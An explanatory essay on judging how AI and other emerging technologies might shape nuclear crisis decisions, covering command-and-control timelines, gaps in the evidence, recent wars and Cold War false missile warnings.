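# Judging how new technologies affect nuclear crisis decisions when there is no precedent

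## What is decided in a nuclear crisis, and where does technology enter?

A nuclear crisis is a confrontation involving at least one nuclear-armed state in which leaders see a real chance that someone will use nuclear weapons. The best-known case is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Such crises are rare, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Governments must still choose whether to buy, restrict or negotiate over a new technology before seeing how it performs in a crisis, so they have to judge in advance how it will affect leaders' gravest decisions.

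Analysts call a technology "emerging" when it has military uses but armed forces have not yet fielded it widely, so there is little experience of using it. Artificial intelligence (AI) now draws most of the attention. It is doubtful whether its effect on nuclear decisions has any precedent, meaning a documented past case similar enough to serve as evidence.

Most of the worry concerns strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed rival sees an advantage in striking first, even in a crisis. Horowitz (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that under this condition, war should come only if one side deliberately chooses it. Stability depends heavily on second-strike capability, a state's ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate. A technology can upset stability by weakening that ability, or merely by making leaders doubt it.

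### The system between a leader and the weapons

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, sensors, computers and links through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. The American version has about 250 separate ground, air and space systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces how it grew piece by piece from the Arctic radar line of the 1950s. The paper also describes two requirements that make the system hard to improve. A genuine presidential order must always get through, and a weapon must never go off without one. These requirements conflict because a change that makes launch more certain under attack can also make a mistaken launch easier.

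Most of these systems also serve conventional forces, a condition specialists call entanglement. As a result, a technology bought for conventional war can end up affecting nuclear decisions without anyone having planned it.

### One warning, minute by minute

Early warning means detecting missile launches by satellite and radar before the missiles arrive. The most detailed public account of what follows a detection is *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) by Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer. It describes the steps the United States would follow in a Russian attack with land-based missiles, which take about half an hour to arrive.

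Infrared satellites detect a missile's hot exhaust plume about one minute after launch. The data go immediately to warning teams at NORAD (the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America), Strategic Command or STRATCOM (which runs US nuclear forces) and the Pentagon's command centre. Software does the initial sorting. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe a system that automatically generates an alert when the processed data exceed preset thresholds, such as those for a heat signature or a ballistic trajectory.

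By minute four, the warning teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that North America faces a nuclear missile threat. If their confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president between minutes four and nine and bring whichever advisers they can reach into a telephone or video conference. The STRATCOM commander then has roughly one minute, from minute nine to minute ten, to brief the president on the threat, the possible responses and their consequences (mainly civilian deaths in Russia), and to recommend a response.

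Ground radars first detect the missiles in mid-flight, between minutes ten and fifteen, and computers then update the predictions of where the warheads will land. The radars are half of a safeguard called "dual phenomenology", which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) defines as the use of two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. The reasoning is that whatever causes a false reading in a heat sensor is unlikely to cause one in a radar at the same moment.

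According to Saltini and colleagues, the US system triggers an alert only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. This is hard to reconcile with Blair's chronology, in which the president has heard the options before any radar could confirm the attack. Perhaps "alert" refers to a first notice in one account and a confirmed warning in the other. If Blair's times are right, though, the cross-check happens while the president is deliberating, not before.

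The president deliberates until about minute 17, then tells the Pentagon which option to carry out and proves his or her identity with a code. No one else has to agree. By minute 20, the Pentagon transmits an order about half the length of a tweet. Crews check it and send the launch signals by minute 22, and the land-based missiles leave their silos over the next five minutes. The first Russian warheads detonate between minutes 27 and 30.

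Launching on warning, which American officials usually call "launch under attack", means retaliating after detecting an attack but before it lands. Estimates of how long a president would have to decide on it differ. Blair's schedule leaves about seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service, in a paper on launch authority, reports estimates of less than ten. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation scholar, leaves two or three minutes at best in a timeline for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group. Each figure is estimated by subtracting the time needed for detection, assessment, transmission and launch from the missiles' flight time, so modest differences in the analyst's assumptions produce a large difference in the remainder. Missiles from a submarine near the coast might arrive in half the time, which on Blair's schedule would be before the president had given the order.

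A president does not have to launch on warning, however. American submarines at sea can survive a first strike, and in Blair's own timeline their missiles start to leave only at minute thirty-five or later, after the Russian warheads have begun to fall. The time pressure comes from the missiles in silos and the command system. Critics of launching on warning argue that the haste could start a war by mistake. Its defenders answer, in the Congressional Research Service's summary, that a president would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. Both sides are predicting how a president would make a decision that no US president has yet had to make.

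The account above covers only the best-documented country. India and Pakistan place their weapons under councils instead of a single decision-maker, and China has a simpler system with less old hardware to replace, as Saltini and colleagues note. A technology that is harmless in one country's system may be harmful in another's.

### The decisions a crisis contains

The half-hour sequence is only one way in which leaders might face a nuclear decision, and probably not the likeliest. Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky (2022), in *Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, report a growing consensus that a nuclear war would most probably grow out of a regional conventional one. They identify five decisions along that path, from nuclear signalling to all-out war. One can add the raising of alert levels, which may come earlier still and which changes what the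 forces can do as well as what the rival sees. The full list then runs:

- whether to raise alert levels, for example by sending bombers away from their bases;
- whether to send nuclear signals, or how to answer the other side's;
- whether to cross the nuclear threshold with a limited strike;
- whether and how to respond if the adversary has made such a strike;
- whether to widen the scope and intensity of the attacks;
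- whether to go to all-out nuclear war.

The time available for a decision varies widely. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, John Shanahan, a US Air Force lieutenant general, disputes the popular picture of a single dramatic choice, observing that a launch on warning might leave minutes, while in other cases leaders might have days or weeks (Shanahan 2025). A president could also order first use with no attack on the way. A finding about one of these decisions may therefore not apply to another. Software that saves ninety seconds matters a great deal when leaders are responding to a missile warning, but hardly at all when they spend a week arguing over whether to send a signal.

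Durkalec and colleagues distinguish two ways technology can affect any of the six. It can change the context, meaning how well leaders can assess the situation, deliberate and manage their forces. It can also change the choice itself, by altering what a course of action seems likely to gain, how far it might escalate and whether the forces can carry it out. As an example of context, they note that people will take a riskier bet to avoid losing a sum of money than to win the same sum, even though the money is worth the same to them.

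Their framework allows each kind of effect to push a leader towards restraint or escalation at each decision, so the same technologies might encourage restraint at one point and escalation at another. Some equipment will have been used up by the later stages of a war. They also doubt that technology alone would determine a leader's decision, since politics, law, fear and humiliation influence it too. That is sensible, but with so many influences, a historian would struggle to say how much technology contributed to the outcome, even with a complete record of the crisis.

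### How technology gets into a decision

Technology enters a nuclear crisis most plainly as a sensor. Documents collected by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, show that the early-warning radars of the 1960s gave about fifteen minutes' notice of a missile attack. A 1975 RAND report, in a later National Security Archive collection (2019), put the time from a president's decision until Minuteman missiles reached high altitude at about seven minutes. That left about eight minutes for officers to assess the warning, find the president and get a decision. Warning satellites, which arrived in the early 1970s, detect a missile near the start of its flight. They roughly doubled the notice, which made launch on warning a much more practical option.

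Technology also enters as decision support, which is software that sorts information, makes forecasts or suggests options while a person decides. The command centres of STRATCOM and NORAD already have programs that lay out options and their consequences for leaders who are short of time. The typical danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it for errors.

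Communication links have a less obvious influence. Seawater blocks most radio waves, so the US Navy broadcasts to its submerged missile submarines from very-low-frequency transmitters at about ten fixed sites. A president who doubts that the submarines would receive an order after an attack has more reason to launch the silo-based missiles before the attack lands.

Russia has worked on Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead, which President Putin described in 2018. Analysts dispute how close it is to deployment. Horowitz points out that an uncrewed platform can stay out far longer than a crewed one, but that in a crisis nobody is on board to notice if something goes wrong.

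Some of the most serious effects may come from technology that is not part of any nuclear system. If AI lets armies fight a conventional war much faster, a government may fear losing before it has had time to think. It might then adopt launch on warning, or authorize commanders in advance to fire nuclear weapons. Similarly, if drones could follow mobile missile launchers, or seabed sensors between Greenland, Iceland and Britain could track submarines, a country might believe it had to use those forces early or lose them. Shanahan adds a subtler case, in which an analyst uses a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text) for routine work, its output enters an intelligence assessment, and the leader who reads the assessment does not know that AI contributed to it.

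The risk therefore depends on where the technology is used. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a round table held in Washington in February 2026, where participants identified eight uses for AI in the nuclear enterprise, from weapons research and maintenance to the direction of forces. They thought research was among the less risky uses and that the risk from decision support was potentially extreme. One panelist argued that the delay human channels impose on a response is useful because it gives diplomacy time to work. This is a fair objection to the common assumption that faster information always helps, although a leader with seven minutes to decide might well prefer to have the information sooner.

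### Rules, learning and the label "AI"

Suppose engineers want a program that tells a missile launch from a forest fire. They can write the rules by hand, such as raising an alert when a heat source exceeds a set brightness and speed and keeps climbing for a set number of seconds. When the program makes a mistake, they can find the line responsible and change it. With machine learning, they instead fit the program to examples. In the most common version, they collect many recordings, label each one "launch" or "not a launch", and let the program adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. It can then classify new recordings, often with a confidence score. But no engineer wrote the rule it applies, and in large models engineers can't read a rule from the numbers, so it is hard to predict how the program will handle a case unlike its examples.

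This method is hard to apply to nuclear warning because engineers, like policy analysts, have no large set of real nuclear attacks to learn from. Engineers would have to train the program on simulated data, as Horowitz notes, and any error in the simulation could pass into the program.

It is hard to say where AI begins. Horowitz uses the term for tasks that people once believed required human intelligence, and he admits that what counts as AI changes over time. Scholars once thought that a computer able to win at chess would be intelligent, but when one did win, they called it programming. Something similar happened with the board game Go. The tendency to reserve "AI" for whatever computers cannot yet do, and to rename it "computing" once it works, is called the AI effect.

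If AI means only machine learning, there is almost no history to study, but a definition that includes older automation adds some sixty years. Parts of the nuclear weapons infrastructure have run automatically since the 1960s, and the Soviet warning system that reported a non-existent American attack in 1983 used no machine learning. Differing definitions may also explain disagreements about current systems. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Five months later, participants at the Washington round table took it as given that parts of NC3 already contained AI.

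There is no case under either definition in which a leader in a real crisis decided for or against nuclear use because of a machine-learning system's output. Horowitz concedes that the evidence for an empirical assessment does not yet exist, and he can argue coherently both that AI will make nuclear war more likely and that it will not. Leaders almost never make these decisions, so it is hard to know what could count as evidence for one argument over the other.

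## Is there really no record of AI shaping a nuclear crisis?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz has a simple explanation for the missing evidence: armed forces have only begun to bring AI into nuclear systems, so there is little to measure. It is easy to hear this as "nothing has happened so far", but a missing record can have four quite different meanings:

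- AI has never influenced a decision in a nuclear crisis.
- AI has influenced one, but the governments involved have kept it secret.
- Outsiders know that a government had AI at work during a crisis, but nobody can tell what difference it made.
- Armed forces have used AI in war, but only in operations that involved no nuclear decision.

Which of the four possibilities is true affects how to judge the technology now. If AI has never played a part, every past crisis is evidence about decisions made without it. If the evidence is secret, some officials may know things that would change the public debate, and outsiders should put less weight on the fact that they have seen none. If AI's effect is hard to isolate, more documents may not help much. Experience from conventional war is evidence about the tools, but someone must still argue that it applies to nuclear crises. More than one of the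 four may be true at once, for different countries or different uses.

### How far AI has entered nuclear organisations

Horowitz's explanation depends on how little AI nuclear organisations have adopted. The eight uses that participants named at the Federation of American Scientists round table were:

- research and development, such as simulating nuclear explosions and the ageing of weapons;
- situation monitoring, which means collecting and combining data from sensors, including those for early warning;
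- decision-making, such as support for conferences between military leaders and advice to the president;
- planning, such as drafting and checking war plans and targeting procedures;
- communications, such as routing messages and strengthening the paths they take;
- diagnostics and maintenance, such as predicting when equipment will fail;
- force management, which covers training, logistics and deployments;
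- force direction, which runs from more resilient communications to, at the far extreme, an automated launch authority.

Only one of the list's eight entries, the one on situation monitoring, describes AI as already in use. The other seven describe what AI may or can do.

AI is also already used in planning, according to Austin Long, a nuclear scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote a background paper for the meeting. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency receives more satellite images than its staff can examine, so machine-learning tools help with much of the initial processing. Military planners then rely on those images for much of their targeting, both nuclear and conventional. AI therefore already contributes to nuclear planning, though at a stage far removed from any president's decisions. Long says this has produced no risky results so far. He may well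 be right, but a good record in peacetime is weak evidence of how these tools would affect a nuclear crisis.

Early-warning systems are still moving to machine learning. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that in 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has also announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and flag connections that analysts might miss. Neither the development contract nor the announced plan shows that a warning crew has used such software on a live alert.

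The president's main decision aid is still a paper one, the Nuclear Decision Handbook, or Black Book, which Long describes as a binder of reference material for urgent decisions. He asks what would change if the same material appeared on a tablet, then if the tablet predicted what the president wanted to know, and then if it recommended a course of action. He presents all three as possibilities.

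In June 2026, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp updated their 2024 assessment of AI and nuclear stability in War on the Rocks. They said that nuclear integration was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continued, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Even with hardly any nuclear AI programme, the Pentagon could still bring AI into a nuclear crisis through its other software, because intelligence analysis and planning also inform nuclear decisions and most American NC3 systems serve conventional forces too.

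Less evidence is available for other countries. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026) cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by China's People's Liberation Army, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The study is useful evidence about what the Chinese military seeks openly, but it cannot rule out secret work, because an army that wanted a nuclear decision aid might not advertise for it.

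Horowitz's theory gives a reason to worry about this imbalance. He expects states to keep older, more analogue procedures if they trust their second-strike forces. He suggests that more vulnerable nuclear powers, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, might find automation more tempting. If so, most of the public evidence comes from the United States, one of the countries with the least reason to risk automation.

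The claim that AI has never influenced a nuclear crisis is quite plausible for software that advises a leader directly, but much harder to defend for software that sorts the images and reports on which the advice is based.

### Few crises in which to look

Even if every command post had used AI since 2022, there would be few nuclear crises in which to see its effects. The exact number depends on how "nuclear crisis" is defined.

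The standard academic collection of international crises, the International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* (2025), contains 512 crises between 1918 and 2021. It covers conflicts of every kind, so a researcher has to pick out the nuclear ones. In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, Bell and Macdonald (2019) adapt the project's definition to define a nuclear crisis as an interaction between two nuclear-armed states that begins with a disruptive event, and in which hostile behaviour changes or intensifies and fighting becomes more likely. This excludes confrontations in which only one side has nuclear weapons, but includes those in which no leader thought anyone would use them.

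Kroenig, a political scientist who studies whether the state with the larger arsenal wins nuclear crises, uses a dataset of 52 "nuclear crisis dyads", or pairs of states. Higgins re-examined his findings in *Survivability Not Superiority* and describes the data as 26 disputes between 1946 and 2001. The first figure is exactly double the second, probably because it counts each pair twice, once from each side. There may be fewer than 26 separate crises, because one crisis can involve several pairs.

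Other counts of crises start from threats. *Close calls of the nuclear age* (Shirtliff and Morgan, 1997) lists sixteen nuclear crises between 1946 and 1985, in a chronology compiled by Morgan, the president of the campaign group Veterans Against Nuclear Arms. At the cautious end, the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) refers to only a handful of crises since the Second World War. That war is a poor guide because Japan did not know that nuclear weapons existed, so the United States could not have used the threat of them to make it surrender.

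Morgan's sixteen crises in forty years average one every two and a half years. At that rate, we would expect about two in the nearly five years since Russia invaded Ukraine. On the Carnegie Endowment's narrower view, we might expect none. So the lack of a clear AI case tells us very little about how often AI would matter across a larger number of crises.

The definitions also affect what evidence a researcher can find. The International Crisis Behavior Project links to a separate list of "near crises", and to a study that identified 109 "one-sided" crises between 1918 and 1994, in which one state believed it was in a crisis and its adversary did not. States behaved significantly differently in those cases. A false warning could easily produce a one-sided crisis, since the state suspected of attacking might not know anything was wrong. A researcher who counts only confrontations that both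 sides recognised could miss the cases where warning software mattered most. The project's main dataset also stops in 2021, before any of the episodes examined below.

Nor do the few nuclear crises resemble one another closely. Bell and Macdonald sort them by whether either side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first and whether leaders can control the escalation:

| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders cannot reliably control escalation |
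|---|---|---|
| Little incentive for first use | "Stability-instability": India and China at Doklam, 2017 | "Brinkmanship": Cuba, 1962 |
| Strong incentive for first use | "Staircase": India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 | "Firestorm": a possible US–North Korean crisis |

AI could affect both dimensions. A program that helped one side find mobile missiles would strengthen the incentive to strike first, while one that confused communications between the two sides would make escalation harder to control. But Bell and Macdonald leave technology out of their framework and list it among the variables that later research might add. They are right not to overload a first attempt, but the omission means that we would learn mostly about one of the four crisis types from a single well-documented AI case.

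### What governments keep secret, and what their files might not show

Declassified files would solve part of the problem, but governments release them slowly and unevenly. A 1975 RAND estimate of how long a Minuteman launch would take appeared in the National Security Archive's collections in 2019. The United States normally declassifies historical records after twenty-five years, with exemptions that can cover war plans, so a routine release on the events of 2022 would not come before 2047. Soviet records are less complete. Horowitz notes that analysts still disagree about how Perimeter, a semi-automated Soviet launch system from the Cold War, worked and whether it was ever fully in service.

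Secrecy also makes the cases that do become public unrepresentative. The *Introduction* to the journal roundtable that includes Horowitz's article argues that cyberattacks that come to light probably had spectacular or notable effects, so they are likely to differ from routine operations. The same would apply to AI, perhaps more strongly. If a program wrongly reported an attack, the error might eventually make the news. But there would be no incident to report if a program moved one satellite photograph to the top of an analyst's pile, or if AI-written text passed unnoticed into an intelligence assessment, as in Shanahan's case.

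Complete files might not settle the matter either, because a leader in a crisis has many reasons for acting. Saying that AI changed a decision means claiming that the leader would have decided differently without it. Scholars struggle to establish such claims even about nuclear weapons, the most obvious factor in these crises. Kroenig finds that states with nuclear superiority are more likely to win. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whose work Bell and Macdonald review, conclude that nuclear weapons do not help a state compel others to do what it wants. Some studies find that the weapons have no effect on the outcome of crises, while others find a limited or substantial one. Bell and Macdonald attribute the disagreement to grouping unlike crises together, which makes the results sensitive to the choice of cases and methods.

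Researchers have half a century of cases and still cannot agree about the influence of whole arsenals, so the influence of one piece of software will be harder to establish. A historian would need to know which version was in use that day, what data it received, what it displayed and whether anyone believed it. Meeting minutes rarely record these details. Machine-learning systems may also be unable to provide reasons for their conclusions, so part of the causal explanation might be missing from the start.

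### Ukraine and the nuclear fears of autumn 2022

The nuclear danger in Ukraine, at least, is well documented. Early in the war, President Putin placed Russia's nuclear forces on what he called a "special combat duty regime", which many took as a warning to NATO not to intervene. The *Introduction* records that by autumn 2022 the Biden administration was seriously concerned that Russia would use battlefield nuclear weapons in Ukraine.

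Counting threats exaggerates the danger. The Nautilus Institute's *How to Assess Nuclear Threats in the Twenty-First Century* rejects the idea that Russian leaders made 135 serious nuclear threats between February 2022 and the end of 2024. Most of these statements alluded to Russia's strength or the horror of nuclear war, or were gestures made without any change in the status of its forces. The exception came in late September and early October 2022, when public and secret evidence indicated that Russian military leaders were creating the conditions for a possible nuclear detonation to stop Ukrainian advances. The nuclear-armed states with the most at stake were Russia and, on Ukraine's side, the United States, Britain and France.

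Both sides in the war have used many new technologies, including hypersonic missiles, cyberweapons, and air and sea drones, though much of this is not AI. *False Sense of Supremacy* (Favaro and Williams, 2023) gives the most direct examples of AI, mentioning Russian deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or recordings) and the Lancet, a Russian attack drone promoted as highly autonomous in identifying and destroying targets. Neither has a documented role in that autumn's nuclear alarm.

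Favaro, of the AI company Anthropic, and Williams, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describe a less direct effect. They argue that emerging technologies gave Russia a false sense of supremacy before the invasion, but the new weapons then largely failed to win battles. As its conventional forces fell short, Moscow relied more on nuclear weapons and threats, and it might do so again after the war if it emerges weakened. On this account, technology raises nuclear danger by changing how hard leaders expect a war to be. It can do this years before a crisis and without being connected to a nuclear system.

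This is the closest thing to a documented case of emerging technology helping to bring about a nuclear crisis, and it fits Horowitz's expectation that people overrate a technology early in its life. But establishing it would require separate evidence that Russian leaders believed in the new weapons, that this belief affected the decision to invade, and that the weapons' poor performance drove the later threats. Each step has rival explanations. Russian leaders may have expected a quick victory mainly because they misjudged Ukraine's willingness to fight, and Moscow might have made the threats anyway to keep NATO out. The journal received the article on 4 October 2022, in the middle of the nuclear scare, and accepted it in May 2023. At that point outsiders could see the weapons, the invasion and the threats, but had little access to what Russian leaders had said to one another.

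Later writers have repeated the argument more than they have tested it. *New Precision Strike Weapons in the Russo-Ukrainian War* cites it as a partial explanation for the invasion. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) extends the phrase to nuclear-armed states generally. It believes these states tend to overrate their ability to control escalation with advanced capabilities and become more aggressive as a result. That may be true, but one Russian case cannot establish it. Even for Russia, the argument concerns a group of technologies, so it cannot be used to estimate how much AI contributed.

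The *Introduction* appears to conclude the opposite, that the use of cyber, space and precision-strike technologies on the battlefield has so far not contributed to nuclear escalation. The two views are compatible if "escalation" means crossing the nuclear threshold, since Favaro and Williams are mostly discussing reliance and threats. But both the reassuring and the alarming conclusions depend on knowing what Russian leaders would have done without the technology. Favaro and Williams warn against complacency, because a future crisis may involve new actors, other routes to escalation and less time.

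Nuclear weapons also influenced the supply and development of new technology in the war in Ukraine. According to the *Introduction*, the political scientist Janice Stein argues that Putin exploited uncertainty about nuclear use, which led the Biden administration to signal more clearly the limits on the advanced weapons it would send. Ukraine responded by developing more of its own, including cruise missiles and heavy drones. If new technology and nuclear fear were correlated in this war, either could therefore have caused the other.

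AI may already have played a more mundane, and perhaps helpful, part in a nuclear crisis. American officials formed their view of Russia's preparations partly from secretly collected evidence, and American agencies use machine-learning software to process satellite images. That software may have helped analysts notice activity at a Russian base in September 2022. This is a guess, and the files that could confirm it are closed.

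### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. Gunmen had killed tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir in April, and India responded on 7 May with strikes on sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Both countries used drones as well as missiles and aircraft before agreeing to a ceasefire on 10 May. Under Bell and Macdonald's definition, this is the clearest of the three cases, because two nuclear-armed states fought each other directly.

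The role of AI is much less clear. A drone can follow a preprogrammed route or commands from a pilot on the ground, so the use of drones does not by itself show that machine learning affected the fighting, let alone a decision about nuclear weapons.

Fabricated imagery is a more interesting lead. Singer writes that propagandists have already used it to mislead heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that US and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and promoted them online. He does not link this to the May 2025 crisis. To use it as evidence about that crisis, a researcher would have to find a particular image, show that a leader believed it during the fighting, and connect that belief to an alert, a signal or an order. Sharing an image would not prove that a leader believed it, because leaders also share false images that are useful to them.

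The main public decisions are known: India chose to strike, Pakistan chose to answer, and both accepted a ceasefire. Less is known about how their nuclear councils weighed the danger, because neither country usually publishes such deliberations. Even clear proof of a miscalculation would not show that AI played a part, since the two countries have miscalculated without it before. Bell and Macdonald suggest, for example, that Pakistan might have been less willing to provoke the Kargil War in 1999 had it understood that the conventional balance, which favoured India, would decide the outcome.

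### The 2026 war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran in 2026 is the opposite case, with extensive evidence of AI use and very little of a nuclear decision. Singer reports that all parties used AI. American and Israeli forces used it to track hundreds of thousands of moving parts, their own and the enemy's, and turned the analysis into thousands of strikes. US forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, an average of about one every four minutes. Iran used AI to help track and target ships and helicopters. As the war went on, Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones could find them, a cycle so fast that one military analysis called it a "90-second war".

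Two of the states had nuclear weapons (Israel does not officially acknowledge its own) and Iran had none, so the war does not count as a nuclear crisis under a definition that requires two nuclear-armed adversaries. It might count under a broader definition, but only if leaders saw a real chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon, and the published accounts of AI in the war do not show that they did. Iran's nuclear programme may have been part of the reason for the war, as Singer allows, but that does not mean anyone considered a nuclear strike.

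Singer concludes that neither the decision to go to war nor the use of AI in it has been linked to the scenarios that worry researchers, in which a machine advises or orders a nuclear launch. He thinks this is because armies need AI to repeatedly find small moving targets, attack them and check the result, whereas nuclear planners mostly choose large targets in advance. This is a good explanation of why AI arrived first in conventional targeting, but it is weaker evidence about leaders' decisions. Singer published on 9 June 2026, only months after the war began, when the public could know little about what advisers had shown the American and Israeli leaders or how they had prepared it. His conclusion fairly describes the public record at that date, but that record would have looked the same if there had been a secret link.

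The most serious incident that analysts have connected with AI in the war was a conventional strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi, who notes that AI had greatly shortened the time US forces needed for targeting, cites the strike as a warning against relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the underlying intelligence. Less than three weeks earlier, Long had suggested in a paper for the Washington round table that machine-aided image analysis might reduce mistakes such as the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Both can be right, since software may prevent some errors and make others easier to miss. To determine what AI contributed at Minab, an investigator would need to know whether the software proposed the target, how old its data were, and what the people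 who approved the strike had checked.

The war is strong evidence that nuclear-armed states will use AI on a large scale in a conventional conflict. Durkalec and colleagues report that many analysts expect a nuclear war to grow out of a regional conventional one. In such a war, AI would probably be choosing among targets and summarising intelligence well before any leader faced a nuclear decision. But Iran could not retaliate with a nuclear weapon, so the war doesn't show how American commanders would use the same tools against an enemy that could, or how that enemy's leaders would react as the strikes came closer to their missiles.

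## What happened when warning computers reported attacks that were not real?

Missile warning has left a much fuller record than any of these wars. In four well-known incidents between 1960 and 1983, American or Soviet warning systems reported nuclear missiles that were not there, and duty officers had minutes to decide whether to believe the report. None of the computers used machine learning, but people now worry that AI will put officers in much the same position, judging a machine's report of something they cannot see for themselves. Official inquiries and declassified memos cover the American incidents of 1979 and 1980 in detail, while the account of the Soviet incident relies heavily on the duty officer's memory.

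### The daily flow of alarms

After the American warning system twice falsely reported an attack in June 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated it for the Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), explains how often officers received doubtful readings and how they handled them.

Four command posts received warning data: NORAD's in Colorado, the Pentagon's, a reserve post in Maryland, and that of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. When something ambiguous appeared, the posts' duty officers evaluated the data in a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began steps to protect the forces. The last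 stage was a "missile attack conference", which included the president.

| | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Display conferences on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

Officers held about four routine conferences a day in 1979 and twelve a day in the first half of 1980, an increase that Hart and Goldwater do not explain. They considered a possible threat to the continent about every five days in 1979 and every two and a half days in the first half of 1980. Each routine conference followed either a real physical event that a sensor had picked up or a change to the sensors. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like a rocket motor to an infrared satellite. Engineers could reduce false alarms by making the satellites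 less sensitive, but they would then risk missing a launch.

Two of the four threat assessment conferences also began with a real object. In October 1979, a radar on the west coast picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a missile launch. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the projected path of one seemed to reach the United States. The other two conferences, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, began without any real object in the sky.

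The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, reviewed the same failures. Its report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. The senators' lower count is probably right, because a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), describes a response below the level of a threat assessment conference.

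Until June 1980, nobody kept records of false messages that arose inside the computers and communications equipment. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that such messages might occur two or three times a year. Faults of this kind caused both of the alarms raised when nothing was in the sky. Without those records, the published figures are most complete for the kind of error that officers already knew how to handle.

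### The moon over Greenland, 5 October 1960

The first of the big American missile-warning radars, at Thule in Greenland, began operating on 30 September 1960. Five days later, echoes from the moon appeared in one of its beams, and the system identified them as a possible missile threat.

A radar measures distance by timing the echo of each pulse. Thule could detect missiles out to about 3,000 miles, and an echo from that distance returns in roughly three hundredths of a second. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds. By then the radar has sent many newer pulses, so a computer can easily match the late echo to one of those and calculate a much shorter distance.

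Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) give the incident one paragraph in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a long, originally secret history for the Department of Defense. In their account, the system predicted no impact points, and both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false. A real missile's path ends somewhere, so the missing impact points were suspicious. They do not record how long the doubt lasted and mention no movement of forces. Afterwards, NORAD introduced better "gating", a way of filtering interference out of the radar's returns.

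Popular versions are more dramatic. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that NORAD received signals of a massive Soviet attack with a certainty of 99.9 percent. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* describes dozens of incoming missiles and NORAD at its maximum alert level. Wainstein and colleagues used official records and wrote for readers with security clearances, so they had less reason than a press office to play the incident down, but their account is brief and was written fifteen years later. The screens may well have shown a very high confidence figure that the officers disregarded. The maximum alert is harder to reconcile with commanders who treated the alarm as false.

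### Test data on live screens, 9 November 1979

By 1979 NORAD was bringing in a new computer system, 427M, and testing its software on the machines that handled live warnings. On 9 November, data simulating a mass Soviet attack passed from a test into the live system.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls this a distortion. The test software was supposed to be running, but its output moved to the regular warning display for reasons nobody could explain. Four months later, NORAD's commander was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had made the error, and he later acknowledged that the command could not reproduce the error.

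The same attack appeared on screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. A later National Security Archive posting lists 1,400 missiles. Designers make test data of this sort to resemble an attack, so the pattern on the screens probably gave officers little reason for doubt, and they had to check the sensors instead. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, leaders ruled out retaliation after six minutes, when the satellites had failed to confirm any missiles. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. That may be true, but they were responding to Hart's concern that nobody had informed the president.

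Meanwhile, ten fighters took off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, also took off without the president or the defence secretary on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that missile crews went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft.

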